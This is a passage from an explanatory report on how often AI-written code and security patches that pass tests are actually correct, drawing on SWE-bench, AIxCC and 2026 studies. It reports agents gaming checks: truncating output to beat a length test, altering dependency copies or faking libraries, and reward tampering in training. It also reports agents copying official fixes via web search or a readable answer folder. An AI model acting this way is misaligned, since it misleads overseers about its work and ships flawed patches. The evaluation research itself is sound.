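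That is an upper limit, since loosening a test also lets wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of the newly passing patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

METR's maintainers give a much lower estimate. They looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. The sample is small, and the maintainers were deciding whether to merge the patches, so they may have rejected working ones because of their style. The true share probably lies between the two estimates.

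### Reading a score when both errors occur

Because the two errors push a score in opposite directions, they partly cancel. They do not cancel for somebody who releases the patches that pass. Suppose an agent attempts 100 issues with these results:

| | Patch is correct | Patch is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Fails the tests | 9 | 21 | 30 |

The benchmark score is 70%, which is slightly too high because the agent really fixed 65 of the 100 issues. Of the 70 patches that passed the tests, 56 were correct, so the correctness rate is 80% and one released patch in five would be wrong. Strict tests rejected the other 9 correct patches. If they had rejected 14 correct patches instead, and the other 16 failing patches were wrong, the agent would have fixed 70 issues and the score would have been exactly right, but one released patch in five would still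 be wrong.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a high correctness rate. The score also counts the tasks where the agent failed, which do no harm because nobody releases those patches. If an agent's patches pass the tests on only 30% of its tasks, its passing patches could still be safe to release if nearly all of them are right.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, the highest-ranked system solved 394 of 500 tasks by the original tests and 311 by the stronger ones. If the stronger tests are fair, about 79% of its passing patches were correct. Scores for the top 30 systems fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points under the stronger tests. Aggarwal and Hu, who also studied 30 top submissions, found that loosening strict tests would raise the median submission's score by up to 9 points. Weak tests inflate scores and strict tests lower them, so when the two errors are close in size,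 the published score can look about right even though many of the passing patches are wrong.

Strict tests can delay the release of good patches. If a project's regression tests check for the exact wording of an error message, a good patch that words it differently will fail, and the vulnerability will stay open while someone finds out why.

### What training on tests does

Unlike a search-based tool such as GenProg, which starts afresh with every fault, a language model carries over what it learned in training, and part of that training often rewards passing tests. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt many tasks, run tests on the results, and adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. A wrong patch that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. If handling only the tested case is easier than fixing the fault, and both pass the tests,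 training can teach the model to handle only the tested case. The model will then write overfitted patches even in projects that weren't part of the training.

Yu and colleagues think this explains the incomplete fixes they found, but they didn't test the idea. Testing it would mean training the same model once with weak tests and once with strong tests, then comparing the patches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier reports of models that tampered with their reward during training, or concealed it.

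Finished models also show this behaviour. In one task that Yao and colleagues describe, a program had to produce a compressed file smaller than an earlier one, and the test compared only the two lengths. The agent's code cut the end off the compressed data until it was shorter than the earlier file, leaving a file that no program could decompress. The truncating patch for `store` used the same trick, but here a comment in the code stated that the aim was to force the smaller size.

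Dan and colleagues ran agents without internet access on programming tasks in Go. Some agents that couldn't download a fix altered the stored copies of outside libraries that the tests relied on, or supplied a fake version of one. Neither change appears in the patch, so a person who read only the patch would have seen nothing wrong. Applying the patch to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there keeps such changes from affecting the result, and patches that will be released without review should be tested this way.

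Training can also inflate a score without any cheating, because the developers' fixes are public. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Agents with internet access can also look fixes up. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model passed 351 tasks by copying the official solution from GitHub, and passed only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. A newly discovered fault has no published fix to remember or copy, so success rates on old issues are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new ones.

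### Where 2026 models stand

Models now score close to the maximum on these benchmarks. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, blocked internet access, and graded every patch in a clean environment. Claude Opus 5 passes the tests on 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 96.9%, and the weakest of the 11 systems they ran on 87.2%. They discarded 33 tasks because the tests were insufficient and wrote almost no new tests, so the scores don't measure how many of the passing patches are wrong in ways the remaining tests miss.

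The best direct evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who examined 4,487 test-passing attempts at tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The attempts were by recent models, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each attempt, an agent listed the task's requirements, looked for ones the patch might violate, and wrote tests for them. It kept only tests that the official solution passes. A second agent then removed any test that demanded something the task description didn't ask for. Of these attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests.

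This figure is higher than the comparable 20% from Yu and colleagues in 2025, but that doesn't mean models have become less careful. Yao and colleagues wrote tests for each patch individually, which finds more faults than strengthening the tests once for all patches. Several of their benchmarks also involve building whole features, which have more requirements to miss than a short bug fix. Language models did the judging, so some of the 1,545 verdicts may be wrong. Still, three of the five benchmarks were new and designed to avoid weak tests.

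There is less evidence on whether maintainers would accept the work of 2026 models. The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists a score of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, which measures whether code is ready to merge. Anthropic, the model's maker, reported that score. It counts all attempts, so it doesn't measure how often patches that pass the tests are right.

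When a 2026 model's fix for an ordinary bug passes the developer's tests, a cautious starting estimate of the chance that it is correct is two in three, and a more hopeful one is four in five. The estimate should be lower if the patch has passed only the existing tests and a test the agent wrote itself. Security patches need separate estimates because a PoC checks something different from a developer's test.

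## What manual review found in the AI Cyber Challenge patches

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) offers some of the best evidence on security patches because the flaws it used were new and people reviewed the patches by hand after the contest. Researchers later gave the same flaws to general coding agents and checked those patches by hand too. Apart from one team with only 11 patches, the best teams and agents got about four in five patches right.

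### How the contest worked

For the final in the summer of 2025, the organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The projects included the network analyser Wireshark, the download tool curl and the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that no model could have been trained on them. Seven of the 42 teams that had entered each supplied a system to find and patch the flaws. According to *SoK*, the systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Nobody could step in when something failed, and three systems largely stopped scoring partway through.

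Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

A patch earned points only if it compiled, passed the project's functional tests and stopped every known crash from the vulnerability. The organisers replayed every team's PoVs as well as their own. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this was meant to make teams repair the cause and not just filter out one crashing input. In the buffer example, the patch that rejects only n = 100 would have failed as soon as another team submitted n = 101. The contest's scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025) also ruled out unrealistic patches that hide a flaw, such as fixing a program that frees the same memory twice by deleting every call that frees memory.

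The organisers then inspected the patches by hand. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for Team Atlanta, which won. Its system submitted plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities, and the organisers gave credit for 31. The organisers did not release patch-by-patch findings, so the team doesn't know which 11 failed or why. Some may have failed on another team's PoV, and others may have been rejected only during manual review.

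### What a wrong patch cost

A PoV was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily over the time allowed for a project, to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's total for each project by an accuracy factor:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions on that project that were accurate. Under this factor, occasional mistakes barely lowered a team's score. A team lost 0.01% of its points when r was 90%, about 6% when r was 50%, and about 41% when r was 20%.

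Suppose a system has found one vulnerability in a project and has 2 points for its PoV. A correct patch, submitted at once, adds 6 points. A wrong one lowers r to one half, which reduces the total from 2 to 1.875. Submitting a patch raises the expected score if the patch has more than about a 2% chance of being correct.

Teams could also link a PoV and a patch in a bundle, which added half their combined value if the link was right and subtracted points if it was wrong. The same system would then end with 12 points if everything was correct, and with about 0.8 if the organisers rejected both the patch and the bundle. Submitting both therefore raises the expected score if the chance that they are correct is above about 11%.

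Spending half the allowed time checking a correct patch would have reduced its score from 6 points to 4.5, a loss twelve times as large as the one for the single wrong patch without a bundle. This scoring made sense for a contest in which nobody depended on the patched software, but it is far too lenient on wrong patches for a real release. It also gave the teams little reason to hold back a doubtful patch.

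The factor did penalize teams that were repeatedly wrong on the same project. Theori, which came third, lost 16.3 points to it, more than any other team. Without accuracy penalties, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. Instead, Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and took the third prize of $1.5 million rather than the second prize of $3 million. Theori lost points for both inaccurate patches (43 of 63) and invalid PoVs (21 of the 55 counted).

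### How accurate the teams' patches were

*SoK* reports how many patches the organisers counted for each team and what share were accurate. The numbers of correct patches and of vulnerabilities found come from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Patches counted | Correct patches | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
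| Theori | 34 | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

Patch accuracy differs slightly from the correctness rate. Under the AIxCC rules, a patch also counted as inaccurate if it didn't compile or if the organisers chose a different patch from the same team to score. A patch that compiled but failed the functional tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

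This matters most for Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, the two teams with many patches and very low accuracy. Both sent bursts of invalid patches for one or two projects, probably because their systems wrote patches in parallel and didn't remove enough duplicates. Only their systems and Lacrosse's patched suspected flaws without a PoV. The two teams' figures therefore suggest being careful with a system that can submit unlimited patches or that patches a flaw it cannot trigger, but they don't show that three quarters of the patches from an ordinary repair loop are wrong.

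The two sources give different totals for Team Atlanta. *SoK* counts 37 patches, while the team counts 42 vulnerabilities with a plausible patch. Neither source explains the difference, so the team's correctness rate is best taken as between 74% (31 of 42) and 84% (31 of 37).

Shellphish's 100% comes from only 11 patches, too few to show that strict checking solves the problem. A system whose patches are right 80% of the time would produce 11 correct ones in a row about 9% of the time. Shellphish did check more than most teams. Its system waited at least an hour before submitting, ran patched programs on random inputs for five minutes to look for new crashes, and had a language model judge whether each patch was superficial or had side effects. *SoK* attributes the result partly to this filtering and partly to which flaws the system happened to patch. Shellphish was credited with patching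 only 11 of the 28 vulnerabilities it found, though faults in its system, such as a wrongly set budget for language models, explain some of the other 17.

### Claude Code on the same flaws

The contest scores reflect crashes, full disks and tactics as well as patch quality. To assess patch quality separately, *SoK* gave all 63 vulnerabilities to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The agent received a working PoV, the sanitizer report and the list of functions running at the crash. It had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches per run. *SoK* compiled each patch, replayed the PoV and ran the functional tests. Two experts then checked the patches that passed.

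Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 of the vulnerabilities, and the experts found the repair wrong for 20 of those (38%). MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57 (46%). Since the results combine three runs, a single run of either agent would probably have done somewhat worse. Claude Code's model fees came to about $120, while checking its patches took one person a week.

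The researchers have an interest in how the contest looks, because *SoK* lists authors from several finalist teams, especially Team Atlanta, and from Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. But the results for MultiRetrieval, Team Atlanta's own agent, are unflattering, which makes bias in that team's favour less likely.

A study that skips manual review can report a much better result for the same kind of agent. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code repaired 16 of the 19 Java flaws from the contest that it was tested on. The study counts a patch as correct if it stops the PoV and passes the functional tests, but this shows only that the patch is plausible. All 20 of the wrong repairs that the experts caught would have counted as correct under that definition.

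The systems from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits produced fewer wrong patches than Claude Code and repaired some flaws that it got wrong. *SoK* notes that the more accurate systems tested patches against several PoVs, ran patched programs on new inputs, or asked a language model to criticise its own patch. The paper didn't switch these steps on and off one at a time, so we can't tell from the contest how much each one contributed.

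### The agents of 2026

Team Atlanta, the winning team, reran this test in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) with the agents available that February. They combined four agent programs (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex, and Gemini 3 Pro) into ten configurations. Each configuration was given a project's code, an input that crashes it and the crash log. It had up to three attempts per crash and was given the error messages after a failed attempt. The ten configurations produced 630 final patches for 63 crashes. The researchers read all of them and had a second person check 456.

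| | Crashes repaired correctly | Plausible patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 33 of 63 (52%) | about 62% |
| Weakest 2026 configuration | about 36 of 63 (57%) | about 60% |
| Best 2026 configuration | about 45 of 63 (71%) | about 80% |

The improvement may be larger than the table suggests, because each 2026 configuration had only one run while the 2025 agent had three. Small differences are also unreliable with a single run, since an agent that repairs around 45 of 63 crashes could easily gain or lose three or four by chance. The researchers found that changing the model made more difference than changing the agent program, which typically shifted the result by only a few patches. The clearest jump was from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6, Copilot did better than Claude Code, but a second run might reverse that.

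If the two percentages in each row belong to the same configuration, the best agent produced about 56 plausible patches, of which about 11 were wrong, and the weakest produced about 60, of which about 24 were wrong. Somebody choosing an agent by how often its patches passed the automatic checks would have had no reason to avoid the weakest one.

These agents are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may do better. They also ran with default settings and without the extra checks that the contest systems had. The flaws may not be typical either, because the organisers chose them for variety more than difficulty. A few were backdoors labelled with the word "flag" that an agent only had to delete.

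### How the patches were wrong

Across the ten configurations, 145 patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Team Atlanta sorted them by what went wrong, and put some patches in more than one category.

The most common fault, with 55 entries, was that the patch stopped the crash but changed or broke normal behaviour. Several agents added a necessary check for a null pointer (one that points to nothing) but also made the function return early, skipping the work that came after. The invented function below shows how this happens.

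```c
void finish(struct record *r) {
    print_comment(r->comment);   /* crashes if comment is NULL */
    add_to_total(r->amount);
}
```

A correct patch skips only the call to `print_comment` when there is no comment. Inserting `if (r->comment == NULL) return;` as the first line also stops the crash, but it leaves every record without a comment out of the total. The functional tests still pass if all their records have comments.

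*SoK* gives a subtler example from Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files. The flaw let an archive use a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) to write files outside the folder where a user was unpacking it. The patch only needed to check where each link led, but it also rewrote relative links as absolute paths, which would break if the user moved the folder.

Another 38 entries were symptom fixes. In one case, a shared function failed to set a pointer to null, and the program later crashed when it used the invalid address. Agents reset the pointer where the crash occurred, which protects only that route through the program. Other code that calls the shared function can still receive the bad pointer. The right patch sets the pointer to null inside the shared function.

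Agents also treated buffer overflows this way. Some enlarged the buffer when the mistake was an off-by-one length calculation. One patch doubled the size of a block of memory, after which the program no longer crashed but silently read meaningless data. When programs hung in an endless loop, the agents in *SoK* often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. That ends the loop but doesn't fix the mistake that caused it, and it may also cut off a legitimate large file.

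In 28 entries, the patch targeted the right defect, but its check was too weak or it lacked another necessary check. For example, one flaw let an attacker make a Java program reserve enormous amounts of memory. Some agents compared the requested amount with what was left in the input buffer, but set the limit so loosely that huge requests still got through. *SoK* describes a different kind of incomplete fix in mongoose, a networking library. The project keeps a second copy of its code in one combined file, and markers in that file make crash reports name the separate source files. Agents patched the files named in the reports and missed the combined file.

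Another 15 entries used a function or data type without regard to whether its result could be trusted. For example, the sender of a network packet can set the length recorded in it to any value, and Wireshark's `tvb_reported_length` function returns that length. The vulnerable code used it to decide how much memory an operation needed, and many agents wrote patches that still relied on it. A reviewer without experience of Wireshark could easily approve such a patch, because the line looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the sender chooses the length.

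Another 15 entries used the wrong kind of defence. One challenge was a variant of a well-known flaw in Log4j2, a Java logging library. Text in a log message could trigger a lookup through JNDI, a Java facility that fetches objects by name, possibly from a server the attacker runs. Many agents wrote a list of allowed protocols for these lookups. The researchers judged that the only right fix was to disable the lookups altogether, because an attacker may still be able to abuse an allowed protocol.

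The reviewers disagreed about the last 4 entries, which were reasonable but imperfect patches. These are too few to change the overall rates much.

Unlike Team Atlanta, *SoK* puts newly introduced bugs in a separate category. In shadowsocks, a tool for bypassing internet censorship, an agent added a `break` statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable. In systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, a patch removed a call that frees memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

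Whether a wrong patch leaves the vulnerability open matters for a release decision. Most of the 55 entries for altered behaviour describe patches that close the vulnerability but break something else. The 96 entries for symptom fixes, weak checks, misplaced trust and wrong defences describe patches that may leave it exploitable.

The wrong patches were also concentrated on certain crashes, with all 145 coming from 34 of the 63. For the other 29, every patch from all ten configurations was either right or failed an automatic check. If each agent had been equally likely to write a wrong patch for every crash, about 58 crashes would have had at least one.

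The two agents in *SoK* did well when the crash report pointed straight at the cause and the surrounding code was enough to work out the fix, as with a missing length or null check. They did badly when the program crashed far from the mistake, when it hung and left no useful crash report, or when the fix depended on knowledge of the project. So an overall rate of 80% is probably too low for a missing length check and too high for a pointer that became invalid elsewhere in the program.

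### Choosing among several agents' patches

Running several agents on the same flaw can help because one may find a patch where the others fail, and comparing their patches may show which is right. Team Atlanta used only the first advantage in the contest. Its system had eight patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed, the same stopping rule as GenProg's. Kim and colleagues report that the best single agent produced plausible patches for 29 vulnerabilities and the whole system for 42. In an earlier trial, the best agent failed on two flaws, and much weaker agents fixed both.

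Team Atlanta tried the second approach in the 2026 rerun. For each flaw, the researchers collected the plausible patches from three to ten configurations and had Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex pick the one most likely to be correct. They told it only that the patches had passed the automatic checks and might still be wrong. They had already labelled every patch by hand, so they could score its choices without further review.

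On the flaws where at least one agent had written a wrong patch, the selector was correct more often than any single agent for every group size except seven and eight configurations, where it tied with the best one. Across all the flaws, it always did at least as well as the best agent in its group. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which agent will be best on a new set of flaws, and a poor guess could mean a correctness rate of 60% instead of 80%.

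Using three agent configurations gave the best results on average. One trial with eight did better by a single patch, but adding agents beyond three brought no reliable gain and raised the cost. The researchers think the selector benefits from comparing patches, because one that repairs the cause with a small change stands out next to one that adds redundant checks or edits unrelated code. That seems plausible, though they did not test it separately.

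The selector had to choose one of the patches, so it could not help when all of them were wrong. That can easily happen with flaws like those in Wireshark and Log4j2, where many agents made the same mistake, so agreement between agents is weak evidence that a patch is right. Before using a selector to release patches without review, a project should allow it to reject all the candidates, then measure how often it rejects good patches and accepts bad ones.

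## How AI patches fare on real, published vulnerabilities

Published vulnerabilities arose by accident in ordinary development, unlike the flaws the contest organisers planted. Software maintainers have since fixed them, so researchers can check a machine-written patch against the official fix and its tests. Reported success rates range from 25% to 90%, largely because researchers counted different things. When the fix is fairly compact, about two in three of a recent model's patches that stop the PoC also behave as the maintainers intended. Models do much worse when the fix spans several parts of a program.

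### Patches that stop the PoC but fail the developer's test

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) tested agents on 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. Of these, 25 were in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. The researchers built each patched program and ran the PoC ten times, because some crashes happen only occasionally. They then ran the project's regression tests, added the developer's test from the official fix, and ran the whole suite again. They included a bug only if the official fix passed every step.

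The agent received a bug report and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC. The researchers ran it once per bug with each of three Claude models:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the regression tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
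| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Opus 4.7 comes close to a perfect score when judged by the PoC alone, but 33 of its 101 successes fail the developer's test. The regression tests would have caught at most six of those 33, since only six of the model's 112 patches failed them. At least 27 therefore passed every check that a project would have had on the day of release. The share of plausible patches that pass the developer's test is between 67% (68 of 101) and 72% (68 of 95).

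From the oldest model to the newest, the share of patches that stop the PoC rose by 12.5 percentage points, and the share that pass the developer's test rose by 16.9. Le and colleagues conclude that models are improving faster at stopping PoCs than at satisfying developers' tests, but this holds only when improvement is measured by the relative drop in failures. The share of patches that fail the PoC fell by more than half, while the share that fail the developer's test fell by less than a third. Among patches that stop the PoC, the share that are correct rose from 56% to 67%, which is mildly encouraging for release decisions.

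A bug in PHP's `range()` function shows how a patch ends up among the 33. The function takes two values and lists the steps between them. PHP labels the type of each value with a number, and `range()` added the two labels to decide whether both values were text. Some pairs of mixed types had a total as high as that of two text values, so the function treated a number as text and crashed.

The PHP developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the two types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which checks the types just before the crash and raises an error unless both values are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch also raises an error on the legitimate call `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP should convert the text '0' to a number and count down from 9.9, as it does with the official fix. The developer's test checks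 that this call returns exactly the right list.

This change closes the vulnerability, but it could break working pages, because websites often receive numbers from forms as text. The count of 33 includes both patches like this one and patches that still allow an attack, although the two have very different consequences after release.

### When a developer's test rejects a good patch

A patch can fail a developer's test and still be a legitimate fix, since the test may depend on a name or message that only the official fix uses. This doesn't apply to `range()`, where the test checks documented behaviour that any correct fix would keep. Le and colleagues left out bugs whose official fix added no meaningful test. They concede that some of the tests they kept may be too narrow, and treat the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality.

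A smaller experiment gives some idea of how large the error might be. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, ran five models on 20 published vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects. He planned to grade the patches with the maintainers' tests, but many official fixes came with none, so he had Claude Sonnet write the tests instead, using the security advisory, the old code and the official fix. He then confirmed that each test failed before the fix and passed after it.

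After publishing the results, he found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting them raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. The best model, GPT-5.5, then succeeded in 50% of its runs. If the Northwestern tests were wrong equally often, between 70% and 75% of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the PoC would be correct, instead of 67%. This adjustment is rough, because tests written by maintainers may be more or less strict than tests written by a model, but it suggests that a minority of the failed patches were valid alternative fixes.

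Many of the other rejections were deserved. In JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, the code that guards against forged requests from other websites made too many exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file but removed the wrong exception, so the forged requests still got through. The patch still passed every regression test. Gatti Pinheiro considers this the most dangerous kind of failure because nothing visible indicates that the patch is incomplete.

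Tests based on an official fix can also be too lenient. While building the benchmark, Gatti Pinheiro noticed that some official fixes were insufficient and others introduced a new vulnerability, and his tests would accept the same defects in a machine-written patch. This offsets some of the increase from adjusting for good alternatives, so 67% remains a reasonable central estimate for the Northwestern bugs.

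### Answers that the agent can look up

As on SWE-bench, an agent may find the published fix instead of developing its own. Le and colleagues documented three ways this happened in runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

Web search was on by default in the first run. The bug was in a Go package for the xz compression format. After reading the bug report, the agent used its first four tool calls to fetch web pages, the last of which was the official patch. It then wrote its own version, which passed both the PoC and the developer's test.

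In another run, the agent had access to the version history of bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug report, an old problem, issue 56, had returned. The agent searched the history for that number, found the earlier fix and copied its approach almost line for line. A human developer would sensibly do the same. An agent working on a live project can also use earlier fixes of similar bugs, so a test that removes the whole history may understate how well the agent would do there. A test needs to hide only the commits made after the bug was reported.

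The third leak came from file permissions. The researchers had given the agent administrator rights to avoid build problems, which also let it read a folder containing the official patch and the developer's test. While working on a bug in PHP's debugger, the agent immediately opened the folder and made edits identical to the official ones.

Blocking one of these routes is not enough, because an agent without a web search tool can still download files with a shell command. Le and colleagues examined 13 benchmarks and datasets used for vulnerability repair. None blocked internet access at the network level, and six kept the project's full history. In their own comparison of three models, they removed the history, cut off the internet and kept the answers out of the agent's reach.

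A model tested on published vulnerabilities may remember their fixes from training. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 older models on 15 real Java flaws and 41 artificial variants of them. They made the variants by altering the fixed code until the same proof-of-concept test failed again. The models repaired the real flaws more often, possibly because they remembered the public fixes, though the variants may also be harder to recognise as faults.

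Mistakes in the test setup can also make an agent look worse than it is. One agent correctly repaired the web framework Fiber and also improved one of its tests. The developer's test changed the same lines, so the grading software could not insert it and recorded a failure. In one full run, such conflicts affected about 32% of the bugs. The researchers now restore the test files before grading, and anyone who measures an agent on past vulnerabilities should do the same.

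### Six vulnerabilities with difficult fixes

The Northwestern sample probably over-represents well-maintained projects with clean tests, as Le and colleagues point out. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an experiment on harder flaws. The company, which sells a password manager, chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities for which a complete fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code. They were in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

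The researchers tested two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each flaw, they wrote nine prompts, some with wrong information about the cause or the repair, and combined each prompt with three setups. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination, or 540 per flaw, for a total of 6,480 patches across both models. The researchers excluded 400 of these attempts (6%) because the model appeared to look for the official patch.

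The other 6,080 patches had these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the last group. Of all patches, 49.3% left the original flaw open without adding a new one, 2.3% closed it but added a new one, and 2.2% left it open and added another. Incomplete repairs were the main problem, and new vulnerabilities were fairly rare.

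More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw without adding another were fragile, meaning they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates small pieces of code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input. Such patches fail if someone finds a harmful input that they miss. A robust fix replaces the component with a restricted version that can't do harm.

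Some of the patches that changed behaviour refused valid input along with malicious input, and these would be hard to catch with security tests alone. Even if a project had perfect security tests, which stopped every patch in the 53.9% group and nothing else, clean fixes would make up only 26.0 of the remaining 46.1 percentage points, or 56% of the patches that passed.

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave a higher success rate for the same study, 47%, and described this as full repair without new problems. That figure is close to the 46.1% that 1Password's page gives for all patches that closed the flaw, so it appears to include those that also wrongly changed the program's behaviour. The clean rate of 26.0%, which excludes those patches, matches CyberScoop's description.

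With carefully checked guidance, 31% of patches were clean, far fewer than the 67% or more that the researchers had predicted. With wrong guidance, the rate was 15%.

These results need some caution. As a security company, 1Password has a commercial interest in news about insecure software, but it published all the patches so that others can check its judgements. The researchers deliberately picked six difficult flaws, and results varied so widely among them that a different six could shift the average a lot, even with thousands of patches. The models ran at their default effort settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. Critics told 1Password that its constraints may have limited what the agents could do.

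Producing and validating a patch cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, excluding the work of confirming that the patch blocks every attack route and preserves normal behaviour. Anthropic, which makes Opus, responded that checks should rely more on running the patched program than on reading its code, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. The August version of the study, as quoted by TechRadar, went further, stating that an unreviewed machine-written patch has a negative expected value. That is plausible for these six flaws, but the rates alone can't establish it, since the value also depends on how much harm leaving the flaw unpatched would do.

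### One attempt at each Java patch

The lowest rate comes from *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), which analysed 319 patches produced by a much simpler setup for 64 Java vulnerabilities from the Vul4J collection. The model received the vulnerable code and the type of flaw, and returned corrected code. It could not search the project, run a test or try again after an error. The introduction names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the descriptions of the experiment and its limits name it as Gemini 3.0 Flash. Gemini 3.0 Flash is more likely, because the reference list cites Google's page on Gemini 3 Flash.

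Of the 319 patches, 79 (24.8%) passed both the PoC tests and the project's other tests. The paper calls these fully correct, but nobody reviewed them by hand, so they are only plausible. Another 42 patches didn't compile, and 164 failed on both security and functionality. One patch stopped the attack but broke a test.

The remaining 33 patches, 29% of the 112 that passed the functional tests, did not stop the known attack. A project that receives a bug report without a PoC would have no automatic way to reject such patches, which is a good reason to write a PoC before asking a model for a patch.

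Results varied widely by type of flaw. The model repaired endless loops in 45% of attempts but never repaired a fault in input validation. For permissions flaws, 35% of patches left the program working normally but still exploitable. These percentages come from few vulnerabilities. The model made five attempts at each, so the 20 permissions patches cover only four flaws. The pattern still makes sense, because how a loop should end is often clear from the code, while deciding which inputs or users to allow takes knowledge of the application.

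Al-Maamari also found that flaws with larger human fixes were harder for the model to repair, which agrees with 1Password's poor results on fixes that span several places. The length and complexity of the vulnerable code showed no clear relationship with the model's success.

### A patch that shipped

LiteLLM is open-source software that companies use to connect their programs to many language models through one gateway. The gateway stores passwords and keys for those models, so a flaw in it is valuable to an attacker. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a command injection flaw that became public in April 2026. Any user with a valid key could make the server run operating-system commands, because a feature for testing connections to outside tools ran whatever command came with the request.

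The release that fixed the flaw restricted the feature to administrators and updated a web framework LiteLLM relies on. The update mattered because a separate flaw in the framework let attackers skip the login. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it.

The security researchers at TrendAI, who had reported the vulnerability, examined the update and could still exploit it. According to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, they bypassed the patch in less than a second, and the version history showed that its developers had used AI to write it. The updated software still had the same kind of flaw, command injection. TrendAI says this happened because language models tend to apply the common, well-documented fix for a type of vulnerability, which can stop one attack without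 removing the cause.

TrendAI also checked 4,459 LiteLLM installations that were reachable from the internet and found that 65% ran a version older than the patch. The owners of the rest had reason to think the problem was solved. Meanwhile, TrendAI's decoy servers recorded attempts to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials.

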